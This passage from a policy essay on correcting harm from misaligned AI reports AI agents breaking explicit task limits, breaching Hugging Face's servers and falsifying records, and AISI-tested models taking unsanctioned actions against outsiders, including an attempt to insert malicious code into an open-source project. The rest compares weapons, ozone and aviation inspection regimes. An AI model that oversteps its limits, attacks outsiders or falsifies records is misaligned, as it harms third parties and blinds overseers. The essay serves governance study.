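The timeline strongly supports criticism of OpenAI's conduct. The company gave many agents the same credentials, let testing continue or resume after three sets of warnings, and unintentionally set impossible tasks. But the claim that the system did what OpenAI built it to do is only partly right. The instructions limited agents to the specified flaw, and METR found that they discussed this limit at length while working to get around it. The case for misalignment also doesn't depend on taking the agents' written reasoning at face value, because they entered Hugging Face's servers and falsified records.

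Both diagnoses could be right, since a negligent company can train a misaligned model. The valsartan affair similarly involved both a contaminated drug and a manufacturer that failed to investigate. But the two problems require different institutions. If negligence is the main problem, courts and insurers could address much of it, with help from regulators who can compel a company to hand over its logs and show who ignored which alert. An international body might only need to help victims in one country bring claims against developers in another.

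Liability has trouble with near misses, however, because courts award damages for harm. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also did not want a dispute. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A victim also has to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face did not know for several days, though its own investigation had found an OpenAI address that might eventually have led it to the company. The panel accepts that tort law can make companies pay for unsafe activity, but says it is difficult to prove causation, define reasonable care and cover losses too large for one firm.

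If training itself tends to produce misaligned agents, even a careful company might not anticipate the problem. Someone would need to compare incidents across companies and countries because, as the panel notes, no single organisation or country sees enough of them to identify every pattern. This is a stronger argument for a transnational body than anything in the liability case. Such a body would need technical staff and access to unflattering internal records, and it would still depend on courts or regulators to make companies act on its findings.

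### The British test

A similar failure occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. From 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, its agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given them open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The attempts failed, and AISI says it knows of no real-world harm (quoted in Willison, 2026).

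AISI had published its report by 5 August, 11 days after the test began. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" in the agents' activity, which was more severe than it had expected.

AISI has no product to sell, so commercial pressure on the tester cannot fully explain both incidents. Loose testing could, since both organisations had removed safeguards and given the models hacking tasks. Those test conditions also make the incidents weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its research agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for customers. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 are not a general failure rate either, because they come from two challenges and a particular mix of models.

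The incidents show that current agents can break explicit limits, cooperate without permission and attack outsiders, and that competent organisations can fail to prevent it. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last. Nobody can infer from two cases whether more warnings will come, or how many similar incidents other developers have missed or kept private. OpenAI found some of its models' earlier misbehaviour only when it reviewed old training records after the breach.

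## Historical cases: inspecting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

METR could examine OpenAI's agents because OpenAI invited it in, but weapons inspectors often deal with governments that would rather keep them out. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons differ greatly in the inspections they allow. Nuclear inspectors mainly check that material has not gone missing, chemical inspectors can in principle search any site in a member country at short notice, and the biological treaty has no inspectors.

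### From international ownership to inspection

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. A government committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked a group of advisers how the world could control the technology. David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company, led the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer contributed many of its ideas. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report concluded that inspection alone would fail, because nuclear power and bombs require much the same plants and inspectors would end up trying to judge a government's intentions. The report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself, so that any such plant in national hands would be a violation regardless of its purpose.

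Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. The Baruch Plan added punishments for violators and let no country veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first. A UN commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

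*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss this failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, fears about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. The order of the plan's steps gave the Soviet Union good reason to think so. But Stalin's bomb project was already under way, and probably no redraft would have persuaded him.

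The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, was a much more modest body. It helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they do not divert material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers, which promise to pursue disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think this bargain became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

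In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may be part of the reason, but so may American and Soviet security guarantees, and many countries never wanted the bomb.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks on nuclear material. They begin with a declaration, in which a government lists its nuclear material and describes the design of each facility. The operator then keeps accounts of the material. If a facility holds 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If the operator finds only 109 kg, the missing kilogram is called "material unaccounted for". Somebody may have stolen it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off.

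Inspectors next check the accounts against the material. They count fuel assemblies, take their own measurements and send samples to laboratories. They also leave cameras and seals in place to monitor the material between visits. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

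The inspectors assume that a government may cheat. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways to do it, such as falsifying records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another facility during an inspection.

The agency also has to decide how much missing material matters and how soon it needs to know. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded". The conversion time is the agency's estimate of how long a government would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts, if it had everything else ready. Inspectors base their timeliness goals, the periods within which they aim to detect a loss, partly on these estimates.

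| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Usual timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Fresh uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
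| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Inspection goals are already loose for the most dangerous material, since a well-prepared government could finish its bomb parts before inspectors who visit monthly discovered the loss.

Nuclear material is particularly hard to account for at large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Frequent stocktaking and cameras help, but the accounts alone cannot rule out gradual theft in small amounts.

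The significant quantities may also be too high. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. A paper from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, argues for cutting the IAEA's figures by a factor of about eight. Moore explains that the agency has not made such cuts because halving the plutonium figure alone would require inspections about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money. The choice of a technical number has therefore become political. If the critics are right, the IAEA has known for decades about an error in its own rules that it cannot afford to fix.

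### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT, accepted safeguards and passed its inspections. But after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium, mainly with calutrons, which use large electromagnets to separate isotopes. Few people were looking for calutrons because American engineers had used them for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as inefficient.

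Iraq's nuclear weapons programme came to light only because Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991. The UN Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and a defector told them what to look for. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts out of the back of a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. In September, inspectors found documents on bomb design, and Iraqi troops held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days. The inspectors also learned of a crash programme, begun after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, to extract weapons material from reactor fuel that was under safeguards. Inspectors had checked that fuel only about twice a year, and Iraq had hoped to finish between visits.

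*Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, reports that Iraq did some of its secret nuclear work near research that was under safeguards. At Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, inspectors visited some buildings while the secret programme occupied others.

Iraq's agreement legally covered all its nuclear material. In practice, inspectors went only to agreed points in declared facilities, where they could check whether a declaration was correct but had little means of checking whether it was complete. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used that power to look for a secret site, and governments rarely gave it the intelligence that might have justified a request.

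The IAEA started a reform effort, Programme 93+2, in 1993 and aimed to finish it in two years. According to its glossary, the agency split the proposals into those it could adopt under its existing legal authority and those that needed new consent from governments. It could begin the first group quickly. For example, inspectors started wiping surfaces at declared plants for microscopic particles, which can reveal undeclared enrichment or plutonium work. The second group became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

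A country that accepts the protocol has to tell the agency about not only its nuclear material but also its uranium mines, its enrichment research, the factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. A hidden plant needs suppliers and staff, so a country running a secret programme would have to keep more false declarations consistent with each other. Inspectors can also visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes the protocol's aim as assurance about undeclared activities as well as declared ones.

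Even with these powers, inspectors often cannot reach a firm answer. In 2024 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 countries that had both the protocol and full safeguards. It was still evaluating the other 62, which does not imply that they had hidden anything. Establishing that a country has hidden nothing is much harder than checking a list of what it has declared.

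The protocol also binds only governments that accept it. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 144 states had it in force as of 30 June 2025, while 47 states with safeguards agreements did not. Those without it included Iran, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, records Brazil's objection that a voluntary measure should not become the standard. The agency took six years to write the protocol, and 28 years later a quarter of the countries it inspects had yet to adopt it. New agreements can also limit inspectors to declared sites. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that a proposed deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia would do this, though it would allow inspections of those sites at two hours' notice.

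An easier correction has also been slow. Countries with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which originally excused them from most reporting and inspection. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that this was a weakness and approved a stricter text. Twenty years later, 13 states still had the original version. In response, the agency has refused to draw any conclusion about them.

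### North Korea and Iran

North Korea's case began with very good detection. Its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Within months, IAEA laboratories found a mixture of isotopes that did not fit this account and suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. In early 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect two waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, which a member can do with three months' notice.

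North Korea suspended that decision and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. According to The Jerusalem Post, it was expanding its uranium enrichment in late 2026. The inspectors had found the discrepancy from a few samples, but no government was willing to do what was needed to make North Korea comply.

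Iran's case shows how inspectors can lose knowledge they once had. Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, Iran limited its enrichment and applied the Additional Protocol. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran told the IAEA that it would stop applying the protocol from 23 February 2021, according to a timeline from the broadcaster KVIA. Ordinary inspections of declared sites continued until Israel and the United States bombed those sites in June 2025.

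Iran has not let inspectors back into them since. In November, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the Bushehr power plant was the only Iranian site the agency had inspected in the previous quarter. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

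The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before the bombing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). That contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors usually aim to detect a loss of such material within a month, but they have not seen this stockpile for more than 17 months.

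Iran and its critics disagree about who should move first. Kelly describes an interim peace accord between the United States and Iran in June 2026, which the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said required inspections. Two days earlier, Iran's deputy foreign minister had said Iran had no plans to allow them. By late November Iran was still rejecting the demands and wanted the US-Israeli strikes condemned, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026). Nuclear sites had also been attacked in a second war that began in February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Grossi calls access a legal obligation, and the treaty supports him. But the agency cannot promise that declared sites won't be bombed, and a government that expects its enemies to bomb them has a reason to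 declare less.

### Chemical weapons: strong powers that members rarely use

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. It bans an entire class of weapons for every member, so it has no privileged group like the NPT's five nuclear powers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks declarations, watches members destroy their stocks and inspects chemical plants. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of members' declared stockpiles, which had totalled more than 72,000 tonnes.

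To deal with undeclared sites, the convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a frivolous request, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters vote. On paper, the convention's inspection powers are far stronger than the IAEA's.

In nearly thirty years, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever asked for a challenge inspection. An accuser would probably have to reveal some of its intelligence, and it would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the other side had moved the evidence. It might also face a challenge in return. The power to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, but governments have less reason to fear it the longer it goes unused.

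Syria was a much harder case for the OPCW. Syria joined in 2013 under an agreement between the United States and Russia, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country by June 2014, despite the civil war. But OPCW staff found gaps in the declaration that year, and chemical attacks continued.

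The OPCW could investigate whether someone had used chemical weapons but had no mandate to identify who had used them. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint investigation with the OPCW to do this, which blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and Islamic State for others. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal in November 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. Its new team issued its first report in April 2020, blaming the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. A year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights.

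This is probably the clearest case of self-correction in the three regimes. The members found a gap in their institution's powers and closed it. They could do so over a major power's objection because their rules required a two-thirds majority rather than unanimity. The change had little visible effect on Syria. President Bashar al-Assad's government never produced a complete declaration, and rebels overthrew it in December 2024. Inspectors got real cooperation only after that, and in 2025 the OPCW said it had information about more than 100 further sites that might have been involved in chemical weapons activities.

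The OPCW also has to keep its list of controlled chemicals up to date. The convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, even if it is not on the list. A new poison is therefore illegal from the start, but members do not have to declare it, and inspectors do not routinely check for it, until members add it to the list.

In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. The Chemical Weapons Convention's list of controlled chemicals did not include the Novichoks. In November 2019, the members added them through the convention's simplified procedure for technical changes, which does not require each member to ratify the change. This first change to the list took effect in June 2020.

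That is 27 months after the attack, which is quick for a treaty. But the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov had revealed the programme publicly in 1992, before governments signed the convention. Governments had known about the gap for almost 28 years, and some preferred not to draw attention to the chemicals by listing them. The procedure worked well once members wanted to use it, which was only after the poisoning in an English town.

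### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not set up an organisation to check that members comply. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention, while also running the largest biological weapons programme in history. It ran the programme partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that it founded around the time it joined the convention. The programme employed tens of thousands of people to work on anthrax, smallpox, plague and other diseases.

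In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. By 1980 the US government suspected a leak from the laboratory, but it had no right to inspect the site. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and expert on biological weapons, at first found the official story plausible. He could visit only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1994 he and his colleagues showed that the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

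By then, people who worked in the larger programme had revealed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s and never included Russia's military laboratories.

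Iraq had hidden a biological programme too, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The 2001 draft would have required declarations from the most relevant laboratories, visits to some of them, and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that July. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat, since a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax and a laboratory can quickly remove the evidence. They also argued that visits would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. Supporters replied that even imperfect checks would make cheating riskier and more expensive.

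The American case had some force, because biological weapons are much harder to inspect for than missing plutonium. But the convention still had no way to check compliance. Its members did not set up another formal group to discuss verification until 2022, and it had only a few permanent staff.

### How long the corrections took

The cases give rough correction lags, although it is hard to date the start of a secret programme.

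| Error | Who exposed it | Time to detect | Time to respond | What stayed broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's secret enrichment | Post-war inspectors and a defector | About 9 years | 6 years to a model protocol | 47 states had not adopted it by mid-2025 |
| North Korea's false declaration | IAEA laboratories | Months | No lasting remedy | It has nuclear weapons |
| Syria's incomplete declaration | OPCW staff | Under a year | Over 10 years | Inspectors still had to search possible sites after Assad fell |
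| Novichoks missing from the list | A Russian chemist | Known from the start | Almost 28 years | New agents still need a vote |
| Soviet biological weapons | Defectors | About 14 years from 1975 | Over 2 years to an admission | No inspectorate |

Routine inspections exposed the errors only in North Korea and Syria. The inspectors were fast in both cases, and both governments refused to cooperate. Better detection could have helped a great deal with Iraq and the Soviet Union, but it would have done very little about North Korea, where the weak point was enforcement.

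These cases make inspection look worse than it is, because something went badly wrong in each of them. When a government decides not to cheat because it might get caught, there is no scandal to record. South Africa is a more encouraging example. It dismantled its six nuclear weapons and joined the NPT in 1991, and the IAEA then spent about two years checking old production records to see whether its account was complete. The agency found no evidence that the account was incomplete. However, the inspectors' job was much easier because South Africa wanted to be believed.

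### What carries over to AI

Inspection regimes of this kind appeal to people who want to limit AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites the IAEA and the OPCW as inspirations for a system to stop large training runs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) calls for an AI body with a role similar, though not identical, to the IAEA's.

Most of the analyses of an "IAEA for AI" in Hatz's review stress the limits of the comparison. Software is harder to monitor than uranium and changes much faster. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work. There is also less agreement about the danger of AI than there was about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz thinks the comparison is still valuable because it gives people concepts to work with, shows what failed and makes ambitious proposals respectable.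 These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't justify much confidence in a design copied from the IAEA, because the analogy is useful mainly for showing what won't work.

The physical differences matter most for material accounting. Inspectors can account for plutonium because a kilogram that leaves one building has to be somewhere else. But someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original, so nothing goes missing. Chips are more like plutonium, and Hatz finds several researchers who would therefore track chips instead of software. One of them, Baker, argues that this could make verification about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, if people develop the methods early enough. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious, noting that chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find them and that publishing a trained model has no nuclear equivalent.

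The IAEA's numbers would also be hard to imitate. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is fairly stable, so the agency could keep its 8 kg figure for decades and the error would stay roughly constant. A limit on computing power would get steadily worse, because better methods halve the computing power needed to train an equally capable model every year or two. Al Ramiah and colleagues recognise this and want an expert panel to revise the limit regularly. The IAEA's experience suggests that the panel would need money and authority as well as expertise, since each stricter limit would mean more inspections and more objections.

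For AI models themselves, biological weapons may be a better comparison than nuclear weapons. The equipment has many legitimate uses, the dangerous product is small and easy to copy, and inspectors would see a lot of commercially valuable information. AI companies could easily repeat the argument that sank the 2001 protocol, that inspections would miss cheating and expose secrets.

Of these lessons, the one about completeness applies most directly to AI. An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centres would have the same weakness as the IAEA before 1991, however carefully it worked. It would need information from suppliers, employees and other governments, and the right to visit undeclared sites. It would also need members willing to use that right, and no OPCW member has ever requested such an inspection.

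In all these cases, however, the people making the false declaration knew that it was false. A defector could expose Biopreparat because thousands of people knew what it was doing. A company with misaligned AI agents might unknowingly file a false declaration because the agents had altered its records, as some agents did in the Hugging Face breach. Its employees could not then expose the falsehood, because they would not know about it.

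## Historical cases: ozone, aviation, nuclear plants and gene research

Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, and future harm from misaligned AI will often be unintended too. Weapons inspectors, by contrast, look for governments that break the rules on purpose. People have long experience of correcting unintended harm in ozone protection, aviation, nuclear power and gene research. Almost everyone involved in these fields wanted to avoid the harm, but they disagreed about how likely it was and who should pay to prevent it.

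### How the ozone treaty tightens its own rules

Around 1930, companies began selling chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants, and later as propellants in spray cans. CFCs seemed safe because they are non-toxic and react with almost nothing. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that this stability made them dangerous. CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields life from most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation.

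A few governments regulated CFCs before anyone had measured ozone loss. In a blog post on the treaty's history, Jehn (2026) lists Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United States as early regulators and says they acted mainly because their citizens were worried. Japan, France, Italy, Britain and the Soviet Union were major producers and opposed regulation. The most the two sides could agree on was the Vienna Convention of March 1985. It is a framework convention, a treaty that sets principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. Its members promised to cooperate on research but did not have to cut CFCs.

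Two months later, British scientists reported that spring ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. An American satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, 28 months after the British report and before scientists had conclusively shown that CFCs caused the hole.

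The first version of the Montreal Protocol required richer countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. They could do this quickly because the protocol's adjustment clause lets members tighten existing duties without a new round of ratification.

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires its members to review the controls at least every four years, with help from expert panels on the science, the technology and the economics. The secretariat circulates any proposal for a stricter limit at least six months before the members meet. They must try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The decision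 binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. If a government cannot accept the new limit, its only option is to leave the treaty.

The voting rule originally required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the biggest users most of the power. An amendment published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, replaced that condition with the two separate majorities. The members have adopted every adjustment by consensus, but the voting rule may still have helped them reach it, since a government that expects to lose a vote has less reason to hold out.

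At the 1990 meeting in London, members agreed an adjustment and an amendment on the same day, which allows an unusually clean comparison of how quickly each took effect. According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the adjustment took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months later. The amendment added new chemicals to the treaty, which the adjustment clause does not allow, so governments had to ratify it. It took effect after 25 months, and only for countries that had ratified it. The Copenhagen adjustments of November 1992 were nearly as quick as the London adjustment, taking effect the following September, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

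Countries also had reasons to join and stay. From 1990, members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them too. Outsiders risked losing customers and suppliers, the kind of change in incentives that Barrett recommends in his theory of treaties. Members could exempt an outsider that proved it was following the rules. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply, and a Multilateral Fund covers the agreed extra costs of switching. In November 2026 the members set the fund's budget for 2027–2029 at $695 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat, though $335 million of that was carried over from earlier years. Every country in the United Nations has now joined the treaty.

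The chemical industry's change of position also mattered. Jehn reports that the main producers backed the phase-out only after they had found substitutes, and that the American company DuPont pushed for regulation because it was well placed to sell them. Some of these substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty had helped to create a new problem. Two small island states proposed controlling HFCs in 2009. The treaty's members agreed to do so in Kigali in 2016, and the controls took effect in 2019, ten years after the proposal.

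The ozone layer will not recover fully until long after these decisions. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives 2066 as the approximate date when ozone over the Antarctic should return to its 1980 level, with 2045 expected for the Arctic and 2040 for the rest of the world.

### The unexpected CFC-11

From 2010 the protocol banned nearly all production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, and official reports indicated that production had stopped. *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, explains how scientists discovered that it had not.

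Two networks measure CFC-11 at 13 remote sites around the world. Emissions add to the amount in the air, and sunlight destroys some of it. Scientists know the rate of destruction fairly well, so they can calculate emissions from changes in the concentration. Old foam and refrigeration equipment still leaked CFC-11, but with no new production, its concentration should have fallen faster each year. By 2013, it was falling more slowly instead.

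NOAA researchers published this finding in May 2018. A year later, other scientists traced much of the increase to Shandong and Hebei provinces in eastern China. They measured pollution plumes at stations in South Korea and Japan and used wind records to follow them back to their source. According to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*, the studies and other investigations led the Chinese government to crack down on production.

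| Period | Global CFC-11 emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Emissions from eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
| 2014–2017 | About 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

It took about five years to detect the illegal CFC-11 production and about one more to respond. The crackdown probably caused much of the drop in emissions, but measurements of other chemicals associated with CFC-11 production suggest that illegal production was already declining in 2017–2018, perhaps before the public report. Eastern China accounts for about 60 per cent of the global drop, plus or minus 30 percentage points. Scientists could not locate the rest because no monitoring stations were close enough. The illegal production also left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in foam and other products, and it will leak out slowly for years.

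This episode is encouraging because the check did not depend on anyone's honesty. Stations in other countries can detect a factory's emissions even if it falsifies its accounts. However, governments have to keep paying for the stations. In Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), the WMO warns that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. At their November 2026 meeting, the protocol's members discussed new stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on how host countries would operate them. They also considered a persistent gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas. They asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily.

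The protocol's definition of "production" also has a gap, because it excludes any chemical that a factory uses entirely as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. Emissions of these feedstock chemicals, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to new research reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

Even with good measurements, judging the ozone treaty requires a long record, because a single year can easily mislead. The 2026 ozone hole was the largest in ten years (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026), a year after an unusually small one. NOAA (2026) attributes the greater ozone loss to the weather and considers the long-term recovery still on track.

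### Aviation: investigating without blame

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Its Council can adopt a new safety standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object. A country that cannot comply may notify ICAO that its own rules differ. This procedure is faster than amending a treaty but weaker than the ozone treaty's adjustment clause, which does not let countries opt out this way.

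Under Annex 13 of the convention, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative. This makes it harder for any one government to hide an embarrassing cause. Investigators should publish a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. Anyone who receives a safety recommendation has to reply within 90 days but can refuse to follow it.

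The only purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. Courts can assign blame separately. The two are kept separate because a mechanic who expects to go to prison will probably say less. Investigators also have flight recorders, which store the aircraft's movements and the crew's conversation in a case that can survive a crash, so they don't have to rely on what people remember or choose to tell them.

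Airlines once handled near misses badly. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then invited pilots to report such incidents, but many did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove the names before sharing what they learn. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Because people choose what to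 report, the reports cannot show how common a problem is, but a single report can reveal that a problem exists.

Since 1999 ICAO has also audited national regulators, checking whether each country has adequate aviation laws, enough inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines. It cannot ground an airline, but it publishes serious concerns and other governments can act on them. In 2015 an audit found that Thailand had not properly checked its airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and Thailand re-examined the airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, more than two years after publishing it.

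Flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates that a passenger's risk of death was about one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Engines, radar and flight simulators also improved over that period, so investigation and reporting do not account for the whole decline in risk.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

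The Boeing 737 MAX passed through this system with a fatal design error. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and if that sensor wrongly indicated a steep climb, the software could force the nose down repeatedly. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

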